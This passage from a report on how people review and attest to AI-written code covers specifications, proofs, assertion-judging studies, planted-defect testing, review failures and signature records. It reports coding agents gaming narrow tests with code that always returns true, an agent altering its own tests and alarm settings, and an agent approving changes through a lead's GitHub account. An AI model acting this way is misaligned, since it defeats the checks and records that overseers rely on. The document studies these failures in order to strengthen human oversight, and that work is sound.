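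The developer has the agent set the wait to 50 samples, restore the alarm's priority and replace its tests. The reviewer then has to run all the tests again, including those that passed the first time, because the wrong wait may have hidden another mistake. Suppose the code doesn't reset its count when the pressure returns to normal, so the count reaches 80 in the second test above. With a wait of 500 samples, the pump keeps running and the test passes, but with a wait of 50 the pump stops and the test fails. The reviewer should also compare the repaired version with the last released one, because the agent may have changed something else during the repair.

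Accepting the change means that every step has enough evidence and that all the evidence is about the version that will go forward. Any later edit, however small, needs its own review before the acceptance can cover it.

A reviewer can accept a change with limits when the evidence supports it for some uses but not all. For example, the maker may have tested the corrected pump with only one kind of tubing. Softer tubing stretches, so the pressure behind a blockage would rise more slowly. The reviewer could accept the change for the tested tubing only. Such a limit needs someone responsible for it, a way to enforce it and a condition for lifting it, such as a successful test with the softer tubing. Stating the limit in the release notes may not be enough, because a hospital might still use other tubing.

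A limit cannot excuse a known failure to meet a safety requirement. If the reviewer accepted the original change with a note that the pump takes 5 seconds to stop, the pump would still be unsafe by the maker's own standard. If 5 seconds would in fact be safe, the people who approved the list can issue a new version, and the review starts again from there.

The record should keep the faults found in review, even after the developer fixes them. On the requirements checklist that Zrelli and colleagues used, the item on whether the requirements were accurate and consistent is marked "TRUE". The comment beside it begins with "No" and refers to a list of defects, which, according to a further note, they corrected during implementation. Someone who saw only the "TRUE" would not know that the review had found anything, or where to look if a similar mistake came up again.

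## Whether specifications, tests and proofs can replace reading the code

Reading every edit is the slowest part of a heavy review, and some engineers now argue that people should stop doing it. They want a person to approve a specification of what the software must do, have machines check the code against it, and then judge the results. Meta's short path is already a partial step towards this, because an author can approve a change using a generated list of what the code does. The stronger proposal would let someone sign for code that no human has read.

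### The case for leaving code unread

StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can get into a company's systems, has gone furthest in replacing code reading. Its chief technology officer, McCarthy (2026), writes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that humans on its AI team must not write or review code. They write specifications and descriptions of how customers would use the product, and agents do the rest.

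StrongDM's AI team started with ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts. Code that always returns "true" can pass a narrow test and do nothing useful. The team therefore wrote *scenarios*, each describing a customer's task from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, compares this in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* to hiring an outside testing company, because the agents can't tailor their code to scenarios they can't see. A language model helps judge the runs, and the team tracks "satisfaction", the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. Agents also built working copies of services such as Slack and Google Drive, so the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour.

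Hiding the scenarios is better than letting an agent mark its own work. However, Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the model judging the software may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote it. A satisfaction score is also a poor measure for security software. If 999 of 1,000 runs go well and the other lets a former employee into the payroll system, the score is still 99.9%. An attester would need to see the failed run as well as the score.

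Robert C. Martin's position attracted more attention, because his book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to write code for human readers. In a post of 23 July 2026, quoted in *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026), Martin wrote that he read none of his agents' code, because not reading it was the only way to benefit from their speed. He relied instead on "extreme constraints", including many kinds of test. One was mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to the code and checks whether the tests fail.

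Mutation testing exposes weak tests, but it can't show that a test expects the right result. The pump agent's tests checked both sides of the wrong limit, 500 samples instead of 50. If a mutation tool changed the 500 in the code to 499 or 501, one of those tests would fail, so the tests would get a perfect score for that line even though the pump would still wait too long.

According to Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026), Martin also wrote that he doesn't review an agent's code for the same reason that he doesn't review the output of a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an agent has to guess at whatever the request leaves out. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, add that an agent may change its own tests. But they also see a useful precedent in compilers. As checking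 machine instructions by hand became impractical, engineers spent decades developing standard test suites for compilers and later proving some compilers correct.

Martin has since modified his position, though how far is unclear. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) quotes posts from August in which he says he "barely" looked at the code. He did read his agents' audits of their own work, and advised others to read them very carefully, especially the parts about what the agents had not done. In October, Seemann reported that Martin had "walked back on his harness use", which presumably refers to the constraints around his agents, but did not report that he had gone back to reading code. If Martin has dropped some of those constraints, part of his original reason for not reading the code no longer applies.

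The third proposal came from Ankit Jain, whose company, Aviator, sells tools for verifying AI-written code. In *How to Kill the Code Review*, Jain (2026) argues that people can't keep up with reviewing AI-written code. He cites data from 1,255 teams, where the teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and spent 91% longer on review. He proposes that people approve the specification and acceptance criteria before an agent starts, and read the code only when a check fails or a change touches something sensitive, such as login code or the structure of a database.

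One reader of Jain's article replied that a full specification in words is harder to write than the code itself. Jain later came to a related view, saying in a talk of the same name at the AI Engineer World's Fair 2026 that a specification can't contain decisions nobody has made yet. Many of those decisions, he said, come up while the agent is working. He now wants reviewers to see the developer's answers to the agent's questions alongside evidence of what the software did. He still expects some manual review, and on one slide he warned teams not to "kill review on day one".

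Seemann argues that reading code never caught everything either, which is probably the best argument for not reading it. A fair comparison would set the faults that specifications and tests miss against those that tired reviewers miss. Reading has one advantage here, because a reader can notice something nobody thought to specify, such as the pump's quieter battery alarm.

Reading the code also leaves someone able to repair it. Florian Herrengt, quoted by Willison in August 2026, describes a team on its fourth attempt to fix a bug. The person responsible for the feature doesn't know where its data comes from and has to ask the AI, and nobody can tell whether the answer is true. Bouchery (2026) partly addresses this problem in *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*. He doesn't read the code, but he uses coding rules and automated checks to keep it readable in case someone has to read it one day.

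### Turning a request into something a machine can check

All three proposals depend on a specification that a machine can check. Lahiri's *intent formalization* means translating an informal request into one or more such specifications. For example, a request for a program that removes duplicates from a list of numbers is ambiguous. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one copy of the 2 and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or remove every 2 and return 1, 3, 4. Lahiri shows that a typical model writes the first version without clarifying the request. A user who meant the second can specify it in four ways.

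| Form | What it would contain | What a machine does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | For 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the answer is 1, 3, 4 | Runs the code on that list |
| Assertion | Every number in the answer occurs exactly once in the original list, and every number that occurs once is in the answer | Checks each answer while the program runs |
| Logical contract | A similar rule, in a language designed for proofs | Tries to prove that the code obeys the rule for every possible list |
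| Domain-specific language | A complete description in a specialised notation | Generates code that provably matches the description |

A test is easy for the user to judge but covers only one case, whereas the assertion takes more care to read but covers every list the program is given. The version in the table, translated from Lahiri's own, would wrongly accept 1, 1, 3, 4 as an answer, because 1 occurs once in the original list and nothing in the assertion forbids repeating it in the answer.

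Models can already write useful specifications. Lahiri reports that assertions written by a model caught only one in eight of a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, though these included some that an older tool had missed. In a more successful case, a system called 3DGen turned the published descriptions of 20 network data formats into specifications, from which another tool generated provably correct code for reading those formats.

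Network formats suit this approach because a standards document already describes them in detail, whereas much business software has no such document. Lahiri acknowledges that most results so far come from small, self-contained problems, and that it is harder to say what "correct" means for software that handles many events at once. Most development also changes existing software, so a full specification has to cover what should stay the same as well as what should change.

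### What a proof leaves for a person to decide

A proof is stronger evidence than any number of tests because it covers every possible input. If the proof checker is sound, the attester can accept that the code meets its specification, but still has to judge whether the specification is right.

Another of Lahiri's examples shows how hard that can be. The task is to find the elements that two lists share. A model wrote a specification with two rules: every element of the result must be in both lists, and no element may appear in the result twice. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". Yet a proof checker would accept a program that always returns an empty list as correct, because an empty list contains no wrong elements and no repeats.

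The repair is to require that an element is in the result *if and only if* it is in both lists. Trying a few answers makes the difference visible. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4:

| Proposed answer | Is it right? | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2, 5 | No, 5 is in neither list | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | No, 2 appears twice | Rejects | Rejects |
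| 2 | No, 3 is missing | Accepts | Rejects |
| An empty list | No, 2 and 3 are missing | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 2 | Only if the order doesn't matter | Accepts | Accepts |

Lahiri calls a specification *sound* if it accepts right answers and *complete* if it rejects wrong ones. A tool can estimate both from tests with known answers by checking whether the specification accepts those answers, then altering them and counting how many of the altered ones it rejects. Researchers used this method to find the fault in the "strong" specification and other labelling mistakes that people had missed. The tool still needs right answers to start from, and no tool can settle the last row of the table, because only the person who wants the result knows whether the order matters.

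A proof can also rest on a false assumption. The pump's developers could prove that the code stops the pump after exactly 50 high samples, but the proof would not show that the sensor takes 100 samples a second. If the maker fitted a slower sensor, the proof would still be valid, but the pump would stop too late.

### How well programmers judge assertions

Signing a specification instead of the code is safer only if people can tell a right specification from a wrong one. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this with 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw up to ten assertions that a language model had written about the results of short functions. They decided whether each assertion was correct and rated their confidence. They were also shown a description of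 each function and its code, which they were to assume was correct.

The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds, and no higher when they were right than when they were wrong. The largest gap was on a function that finds the elements two lists share, much like Lahiri's example. About 92% of the participants who saw the correct assertion recognised it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed the fault. The incorrect assertion was wrong if the first list contained a shared number twice.

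At these rates, an approved assertion is only slightly more likely to be correct than an unreviewed one. If one assertion in five is wrong, programmers would correctly approve about 59% of all the assertions and wrongly approve another 10%, so roughly 15% of the approved assertions would still be wrong. An attester's review would have reduced the error rate only from 20% to 15%, but the attester would feel quite sure of the result.

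Kaufman and Murali found no overall benefit from adding plain-English comments to explain assertions. Some assertions came with an accurate comment, some with a faulty one, and some with none. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required made people less accurate than accurate comments did, and more confident than having no comment did. A signer who asks the agent to explain a specification may therefore become more confident without judging it any better.

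Choosing a more senior signer may not solve the problem either. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience of programming or of writing assertions made people more accurate. Participants spent about 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they wrongly accepted. Taking longer may help, but these times don't show that slowing everyone down would catch more errors, because people who already suspect a fault will spend time confirming it.

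In a follow-up, ten developers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They misjudged 11 of the 50, relying at least partly on intuition in seven of those cases. When they decided that an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through a counterexample, mostly to confirm an earlier suspicion.

The study's relevance to attesters is limited because the functions were short, the participants had nothing at stake, and older models wrote the assertions. A more important limit is that "incorrect" meant that an assertion rejected at least one right answer. People often notice such a fault because correct code fails the check. An assertion that is too weak, like the specification that accepts an empty list, produces no such failure. The study covers weak assertions only through ratings of how completely each one described its function. Those ratings rose with the number of bugs the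 assertion could catch, but the correlation was only 0.18. Kaufman and Murali infer that developers grasp completeness intuitively, which seems a generous reading of so weak a correlation.

People who sign specifications should probably test them rather than rely on reading them. They can first write down the right answers for several inputs, including awkward ones such as an empty list or a repeated number. They can then run the specification on those answers and on some deliberately wrong ones, as in the table for the two lists. The small study in which developers approved or rejected concrete examples offers some support for this.

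### A platform whose operator could not review the code

Ferris and Bonilla describe an operator with no formal training in software engineering who used agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handles scheduling and payroll and helps with note-taking. She could not have built it alone, and she could not realistically check it by reading the code. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

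She controlled the work mainly through a few decisions. She described each feature and approved the agent's plan before it wrote any code. The change then had to pass the project's tests and a review by a second agent that had not seen the first agent's conversation. She then tried the feature herself on a private copy of the platform, and nothing reached the live version without her approval. She also decided which lessons the agents could store for later sessions. The agents could not read or alter live data directly, even by mistake.

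She told the interviewers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." To check a test, she had the fault it was supposed to catch recreated and confirmed that the test then failed. Ferris and Bonilla also compared her accumulated checks with four outside references on security, including US health-privacy rules, that had not been used to build them. The checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82%. This is a good result for someone without training, but it means only that a check existed for each of those 69 items.

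The process worked well for anything she could see on a screen. The worst failures were in things she could learn about only through other software:

| What the operator saw | What was actually happening |
|---|---|
| The backup monitors reported success | Several monitors checked only that steps in the backup process had happened, without establishing that a usable backup existed |
| An audit reported no failure | The audit had stopped running |
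| A report gave a pass rate | The report counted only the checks that had returned a result, so missing checks disappeared from the total |
| A monitor reported a failure and started a repair | The monitor had mistaken a long but legitimate task for a failure, and its repeated repairs disrupted the platform |

A pass rate can leave out checks that never ran, which is easy to overlook. If 10 of 100 required checks never start and the other 90 pass, the report gives a pass rate of 100%. An attester who relies on such a report should ask how many checks should have run and for evidence that each one did.

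The reviewing agents also came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, and Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the reviewers could share its blind spots. For difficult decisions, the operator could put the same question to models from several companies, without showing any of them the others' answers.

This case shows that someone who can't review code can still exercise real control over a working system, and that a reassuring report can be empty. A single case can't show how often such failures happen, or whether a trained engineer reading the code would have had fewer. Ferris and Bonilla did not assess whether the platform was secure or complied with the law. They also warn that the operator's account may be too favourable, because she helped create both the platform and its controls.

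### When someone could attest to unread code

Leaving the code unread looks reasonable for some software. Stannard's *Software 2.0* describes a program that splits up the commands an AI assistant wants to run, so that another program can decide whether to ask a person for permission. It does one narrow job and warns when a command is too complex to analyse. Stannard can test it on thousands of sample commands with known answers in under a minute, and he uses it in his own product, where he soon sees its mistakes. Even so, he thinks people should read most AI-written code, because ordinary applications handle personal data, passwords and outside connections that are hard to check.

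The bank's currency-rounding function could qualify too. It takes an amount and returns an amount, so a proof can cover every possible input. The specification is a few lines long, but somebody from the payments team still has to decide what happens to half a cent and whether a refund rounds the same way as a charge. They also have to decide whether amounts should be rounded separately at all. If a customer repays $100 in three equal instalments, each rounds to $33.33 and the bank receives $99.99, a cent less than it is owed, even though the proof is valid.

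For an attester to sign without anyone having read the code, several things should be true:

- Someone who understands the use has approved the specification, after trying it on wrong answers as well as right ones.
- The checks come from the specification, and the agent that wrote the code could not edit them.
- Somebody has planted faults to confirm that the checks can fail, and has confirmed that every check ran on the version going forward.
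- Something other than the specification limits what else the code can do. The rounding function, for example, should have no access to files, networks or customer records.
- Someone can work out what went wrong and repair it if the software fails.

The fourth condition guards against much of what a reader would catch in a heavy review. Nobody is looking for unrequested changes, so the surrounding system has to make the dangerous ones impossible. The pump change fails this condition because the agent could edit the alarm settings. The bank's loan calculator would probably fail the first condition, since few people could write down everything a lending decision must take into account. Meeting all five conditions would not remove a standard's requirement that a person review the source code.

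The wording of the attestation would have to change as well. Looney argues in *Code Review (As We Know It) Must Die* that an approval should still vouch for every line, even if the approver's confidence comes from tests and tools. An attester can accept responsibility for lines they have not read, but they cannot truthfully say they checked them. The word "verified" does not make this difference clear. A practitioner quoted in Fowler's *Fragments* (2026) points out that the word used to mean "read by you" and now has to include checks by tests and other tools.

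For the rounding function, an honest statement might read:

> The head of payments and I approved version 4 of the rounding specification. Nobody has read the code. A proof checker confirmed that build 212 meets the specification for every amount up to $10 million. A separate check confirmed that the function cannot reach files, networks or customer records. I have not checked whether rounded instalments add up to the full loan, and nobody should use the function for instalments until the payments team has checked this.

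A colleague who wants to use the function for loan instalments would learn from this statement that they can't yet. If the record contained only the word "approved", they would have no reason to ask whether they could.

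## How reviews fail and how to measure whether they work

Code can also go unread while everyone believes a person has read it. An approval click is weak evidence of a review, so an organisation needs other evidence to know whether its reviews work.

### A wrong price at Moonwell

Moonwell is a lending protocol, a set of programs on a blockchain that lend cryptocurrency against collateral. When a borrower's collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay some of the loan and take collateral in exchange. The programs get prices from a component called an oracle. One type of collateral is cbETH, a token that was worth about 1.12 ether in February 2026. To price it in dollars, the oracle has to multiply 1.12 by the dollar price of ether.

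On 15 February, a routine update to Moonwell's price feeds took effect. The new configuration for cbETH left out a multiplication step, so the oracle priced a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Trading bots immediately began repaying about a dollar of debt for each token they seized. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, which quotes Moonwell's post-mortem, reports that the bots took 1,096 cbETH and left the protocol with $1.78 million of bad debt. The Cryptonomist (2026) reports net losses of about $2.68 million across some 181 borrowers.

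The update had passed several checks. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous account, GitHub's Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. The pull request then passed human review, and 99.1% of the votes in Moonwell's governance ballot favoured the update. A risk manager noticed the wrong price within four minutes and almost entirely stopped new borrowing of cbETH, but the bots kept seizing collateral. Correcting the oracle required a five-day vote and waiting period that nobody could bypass.

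The pull request named Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, attributes the loss to faulty code the model co-authored. But the published accounts do not establish that the model wrote the faulty part. Rekt lists Claude's contributions as a few small repairs, none of them to the price formula. One was a check that the price is above zero, which the incorrect price of $1.12 passes. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened his criticism and said even senior developers could have made the same mistake. People approved an agent-assisted change that did something they had not intended, regardless of who wrote the faulty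 part.

The fault was easier to see in the result than in the code. A reviewer who had first written down the expected price, about $2,200, could have compared it with the oracle's output. Comparing every price before and after the update would also have exposed the fault, since an infrastructure upgrade should leave prices roughly unchanged. Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy, quoted by Protos, points out that the project had no test for whether a price was sensible. It had good reason to write one, because two earlier oracle failures had cost it millions of dollars the previous autumn.

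### The traces that failed reviews leave

The accounts of Moonwell don't include how long the human reviewers spent or what they checked, so outsiders can't tell why they missed the fault. A company investigating its own reviews has more evidence, because different kinds of failure leave different traces.

| Failure | What it leaves behind | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval without reading | A large change approved within minutes, with no questions and some files never opened | The reviewer had already read the code with its author |
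| Trust in fluent output | Review notes that repeat the agent's summary, and no sign that anyone ran the code | The change was simple and the summary was right |
| Attention spent on style | Comments about names and layout, none about behaviour | The behaviour was correct |
| Fatigue | Faster approvals and fewer comments towards the end of a long queue | The easy changes came last |
| Deadline pressure | Approvals that bunch up just before a release, with problems postponed until later | Teams finish work just before a release anyway |

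Every sign of a failed review could have an innocent explanation, so a single case proves little. A pattern over months is better evidence, and so is how well the reviewer can explain part of the change when asked.

*Scaling Code Reviews*, by Salesforce engineers Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that AI tools helped increase the company's volume of code by about 30%. Pull requests regularly grew beyond 20 files and 1,000 lines, yet the time reviewers spent on the largest ones levelled off or fell. Appajodu and Boyapati take this to mean that reviewers were no longer meaningfully engaging with the changes. They don't publish the review times, and their article promotes a review tool that Salesforce built in response. Some of the extra code may also have been repetitive and quick to read. Still, a larger change should normally take longer to review, so their explanation is the most likely.

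On public GitHub projects, a review may not involve a person. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a count in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. When people did take part, they were often steering an agent rather than giving their own assessment. A company that reports its number of reviews as evidence of human oversight should therefore leave out reviews by agents and comments that only tell an agent what to do next.

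Comments on style can make a change look well examined. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) had Copilot review code with known security flaws. It often missed critical ones, such as SQL injection, and commented mainly on style and typos. Newer versions may do better, but a change can still feel checked to an attester once its author has resolved several comments, even if none of them concerned what the code does.

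*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which developers worked with an AI assistant on code with security problems that nobody had pointed out. Only two participants caught any. One noticed that a program for updating user profiles trusted the identity stated in the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were further security concerns, and it raised one. The remaining 12 either didn't check for security or were satisfied with code that still had weaknesses.

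Fatigue and deadlines make all of this worse, though there is little evidence about AI-written code in particular. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) reviews research linking decision fatigue and frequent task switching to slower and less effective reviews. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) links time pressure to hasty inspection and to approvals that consist of "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). People under pressure also seem likely to rely more on an AI system's judgement, but the study that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites for this effect concerned pathologists rather than programmers, as the paper acknowledges.

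### What developers report about their own reviews

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who were using coding agents in August and September 2026. When reviewing an agent's code, 63% compared the output with the requirements and 56% inspected the lines changed. Only 21% relied on another developer. Of the 202 who answered the question, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code.

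Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who felt more pressure to keep up with colleagues were slightly more likely to agree (a correlation of about 0.2). About half also found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. One said that shifting from writing code to reviewing it changed "how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week".

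Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did while producing the code. A reviewer who looked only at the edited lines would not know if an agent had read a file of passwords or deleted a database. Agents often ask permission for such actions, but 64% of the developers often approved at least one kind without looking closely. The share was nearly the same, 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code.

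About a third of the developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven kinds of action, they reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers did. Wu and colleagues can't explain this from a survey. Some of these developers may run their agents in isolated test environments, where a quick approval does little damage.

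These are self-reports from volunteers, most of them in the United States. Wu and colleagues discarded about two thirds of the submissions, largely because people had completed the survey implausibly fast. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true share who compare output with requirements could well be lower than 63%.

### What experiments have measured

A count of the defects people find in agent-written code would be more useful than a survey, but no controlled experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to provide one. Kaufman and Murali's experiment with AI-written assertions came close, but an assertion is much shorter than a program.

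*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people read code differently when they think AI wrote it. Thirty-two practitioners reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file, while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but some parts were labelled as generated by CodeForgeAI, a fictional tool. Each part had the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference in reading came from the label.

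Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at a part when it had the label. However, their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as a sign that they read no more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score how many participants found and told them so in advance. The extra time may have helped, since an earlier study they cite found that people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults. The longer viewing times fit with *Plausible Is Not Enough*, in which most of the 239 practitioners surveyed reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests. Nobody has shown that this wariness leads reviewers to find more of the faults in AI-written code.

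The best available figures for detection are older and concern code that people wrote. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano and colleagues planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews:

| What reviewers started with | Planted issues found (median) | Average time | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the code | 50% | 42 minutes | 3.5 |
| A review by ChatGPT | 50% | 56 minutes | 3.7 |
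| A review listing every planted issue | 100% | 57 minutes | 3.8 |

The differences in time and confidence are small enough that they could be due to chance. Reviewers who had missed half of the issues felt about as sure of their work as those who had been given all of them, so an attester's confidence is poor evidence of a good review. The 50% figure doesn't transfer directly to software for a pump or a bank, because most of the planted issues made code harder to maintain rather than wrong, and the reviewers did not know the programs beforehand.

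### How much a person can read

The experiment also gives a rough reading speed. The programs averaged about 250 lines, so reviewers who had only the code worked at about 360 lines an hour and still missed half of the issues. Older research on code inspection proposed reading rates too, but for teams in which people wrote everything, and no rate has been established for agents' code. Suppose, then, that a careful reviewer manages 300 lines an hour. If an agent produces 5,000 lines, reading them takes

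5,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 16.7 hours.

That is more than two full working days. A reviewer who can concentrate for four hours a day would need more than four days. A 1,000-line pull request, a size Salesforce regularly exceeded, would take over three hours.

A team can do the same calculation for a whole week. At 300 lines an hour, six reviewers with five hours each can read 9,000 lines. If the team merges 40,000 lines that week, either the reviewers are reading much faster or they aren't reading most of the code. The team can still choose which 9,000 lines to review, but it shouldn't let anyone sign a statement that a person read all 40,000.

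The same calculation can be applied to individuals. After the Moonwell loss, people noticed that the developer who had submitted the pull request had made over 1,000 commits (saved sets of edits) in a week. In a 40-hour week, that is less than two and a half minutes per commit. Some commits are tiny and tools can make others automatically, so the number doesn't prove carelessness. But a company that saw it in its own records should ask who was checking the work.

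### Testing a review with planted defects

The most direct way to measure a review process is to plant known defects in some changes and count how many the reviewers find. Someone outside the review team should plant them in copies of real changes, which the release system must be unable to deploy. The defects should resemble mistakes that agents have made in the company's own code, such as mixing up units or changing a setting without being asked. If an agent would have written tests and a description to match its mistake, the planted version should include those too. The changes go through the usual queue to the usual reviewers, who know that such tests happen but not when.

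If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted defects, the observed detection rate is 70%, but with so few defects the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. If they caught 70 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 79%.

The result also gives an estimate of how many real defects remain. Suppose that during the test the reviewers also found 10 defects that nobody had planted. If they find real defects at the same rate, those 10 are 70% of the total, so there were about 14 (10 ÷ 0.7) and about 4 remain. The uncertainty in the detection rate carries over:

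| If the true detection rate is | Real defects in total | Still there |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | About 11 | About 1 |
| 70% | About 14 | About 4 |
| 46% | About 22 | About 12 |

The estimate of "about 4" is therefore a best guess within a range of roughly 1 to 12, and even that range assumes that the planted defects were as hard to find as the real ones. Planted defects are often easier to find because a person has to think of them, and reviewers are most likely to miss the defects nobody would think of. If reviewers find only 40% of real defects, finding 10 means that 15 remain.

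Reviewers can score perfectly on a test of planted defects by rejecting everything, so the test also needs clean changes. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) used 65 planted defects and 69 clean changes to test AI reviewers of scientific code. The model that caught the most defects, 46 of the 47 that reached it, also wrongly rejected 40 of the clean changes. Human reviewers might make a different trade-off, but they should be scored the same way. The scoring should also count a defect as caught only if the reviewer identifies it, because a reviewer could reject a change over a badly named variable and miss the wrong dose calculation in it.

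It is also a mistake to count repeated reviews of the same defects as independent evidence. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared AI code review methods on eight cases, with three runs per case. One method found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. If all the runs were independent, a difference that large would occur by chance only 1.7% of the time. After Kwon allowed for there being only eight different cases, the figure rose to 6.25%, above the usual 5% threshold. Likewise, if a company shows the same four defects to five reviewers, it has 20 results but evidence about only four defects, so the true interval is wider than 46% to 88%.

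Managers can game a planted-defect test by making the defects obvious, and reviewers can game it by warning each other or learning to recognise the planted changes. Using the scores to rank individuals encourages both. Looking at which defects most reviewers missed is more useful. If nobody noticed that an agent had weakened a test, the remedy is probably a new step in the review rather than a warning to one person.

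Most planted tests also cover only whether the code meets its requirement. To test whether reviewers question the requirement itself, the company could plant a bad one, such as the pump's 10 ml alarm, with code that implements it correctly. If every reviewer approves the change, the company should not ask reviewers to attest that a requirement is right.

### Second readers, rejection rates and time

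In a second-reader audit, another qualified person reviews a random sample of approved changes from scratch, without seeing the first reviewer's notes. Any defects they find arose in real work, so the results don't depend on planted defects being realistic.

Comparing the two lists gives another estimate of how many defects remain. Suppose the first reader finds 10 defects and the second finds 8, of which 6 are also on the first list. The second reader caught 6 of the first reader's 10, so they detect about 60% of defects. If their 8 defects are 60% of the total, there were about 13. The two readers found 12 different defects between them, so about one remains undetected.

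This estimate is too low when both reviewers miss the same defects. In the earlier example, two reviewers relied on the same agent-written summary. Both missed the same 20 of 100 defects, and each found 70 of the other 80. They would have about 61 defects in common, so the estimated total would be 70 × 70 ÷ 61, or about 80. Between them they would have found about 79, so only one defect would seem to remain when there were actually about 21. The audit sample can also mislead, because a team that chooses its own changes for audit will be tempted to choose its best ones. Somebody outside the team should therefore draw the sample.

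Rejection rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A review process that never rejects anything is suspicious, but a high rate doesn't show that reviewers are finding faults. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Maintainers may reject a change because somebody has already fixed the problem or because they no longer want the feature. If managers set a target rejection rate, reviewers can meet it by rejecting changes over trivial matters, and authors can keep their own rates low by getting informal approval before the formal review.

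The share of comments that lead to edits is somewhat more informative. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), projects adopted 56.5% of code suggestions from human reviewers and 16.6% of those from AI agents. But a reviewer can raise this figure too, by suggesting only small, uncontroversial edits. In the same study, reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-generated code than over human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers looked more closely or that the code needed more explanation.

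Time per change is the easiest measure to collect and probably the easiest to game, since a reviewer can leave a change open without reading it. It can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how carefully people review. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which showing AI-suggested fixes to reviewers increased the time they spent looking at a change by 5.5%, which the company considered undesirable. A later trial, with the fixes collapsed by default for reviewers, found no increase. A manager who saw only the times might have mistaken the effects of these display changes for changes in how carefully reviewers worked.

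Review time can still help find reviews that can't have happened, since nobody can read 5,000 lines in twenty minutes. A company could set a generous limit, say 2,000 lines an hour, and ask anyone who exceeds it in a heavy review to explain part of the change without the agent's help. This should be easy for a reviewer who studied the code beforehand, but one who only clicked "approve" would have to go back and read it.

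## What the signature says and what record supports it

A reviewer who has done the work still has to report it in a form others can use. The phrase "reviewed and approved" doesn't specify which version the reviewer examined, what they compared it with, or whether they read the code or only a report about it. When agents do much of the work, the phrase may not even show that a person was involved.

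*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes such a case at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit analysis software. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a business protects its customers' data. It required someone other than the author to approve every change to the main branch. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 changes complied, excluding automatic dependency updates. But for 71 of them, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the GitHub account of Manji, the technical lead. Manji had made the decision behind some of these approvals and left others to the agent. Nobody recorded which were which, and GitHub showed them all as ordinary approvals by Manji.

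One of the company's engineers also used agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided whether to approve the code. Signing for that could be reasonable, but most people would take "approved" to mean that the engineer had read the code.

### The US rule on electronic signatures

A good model for a better record is the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), known as 21 CFR Part 11. It covers electronic records that FDA regulations require, including many of a pump maker's. Under section 11.50, in the text current to 6 August 2026, a signed record must show three things:

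- the signer's printed name
- the date and time of signing
- the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship"

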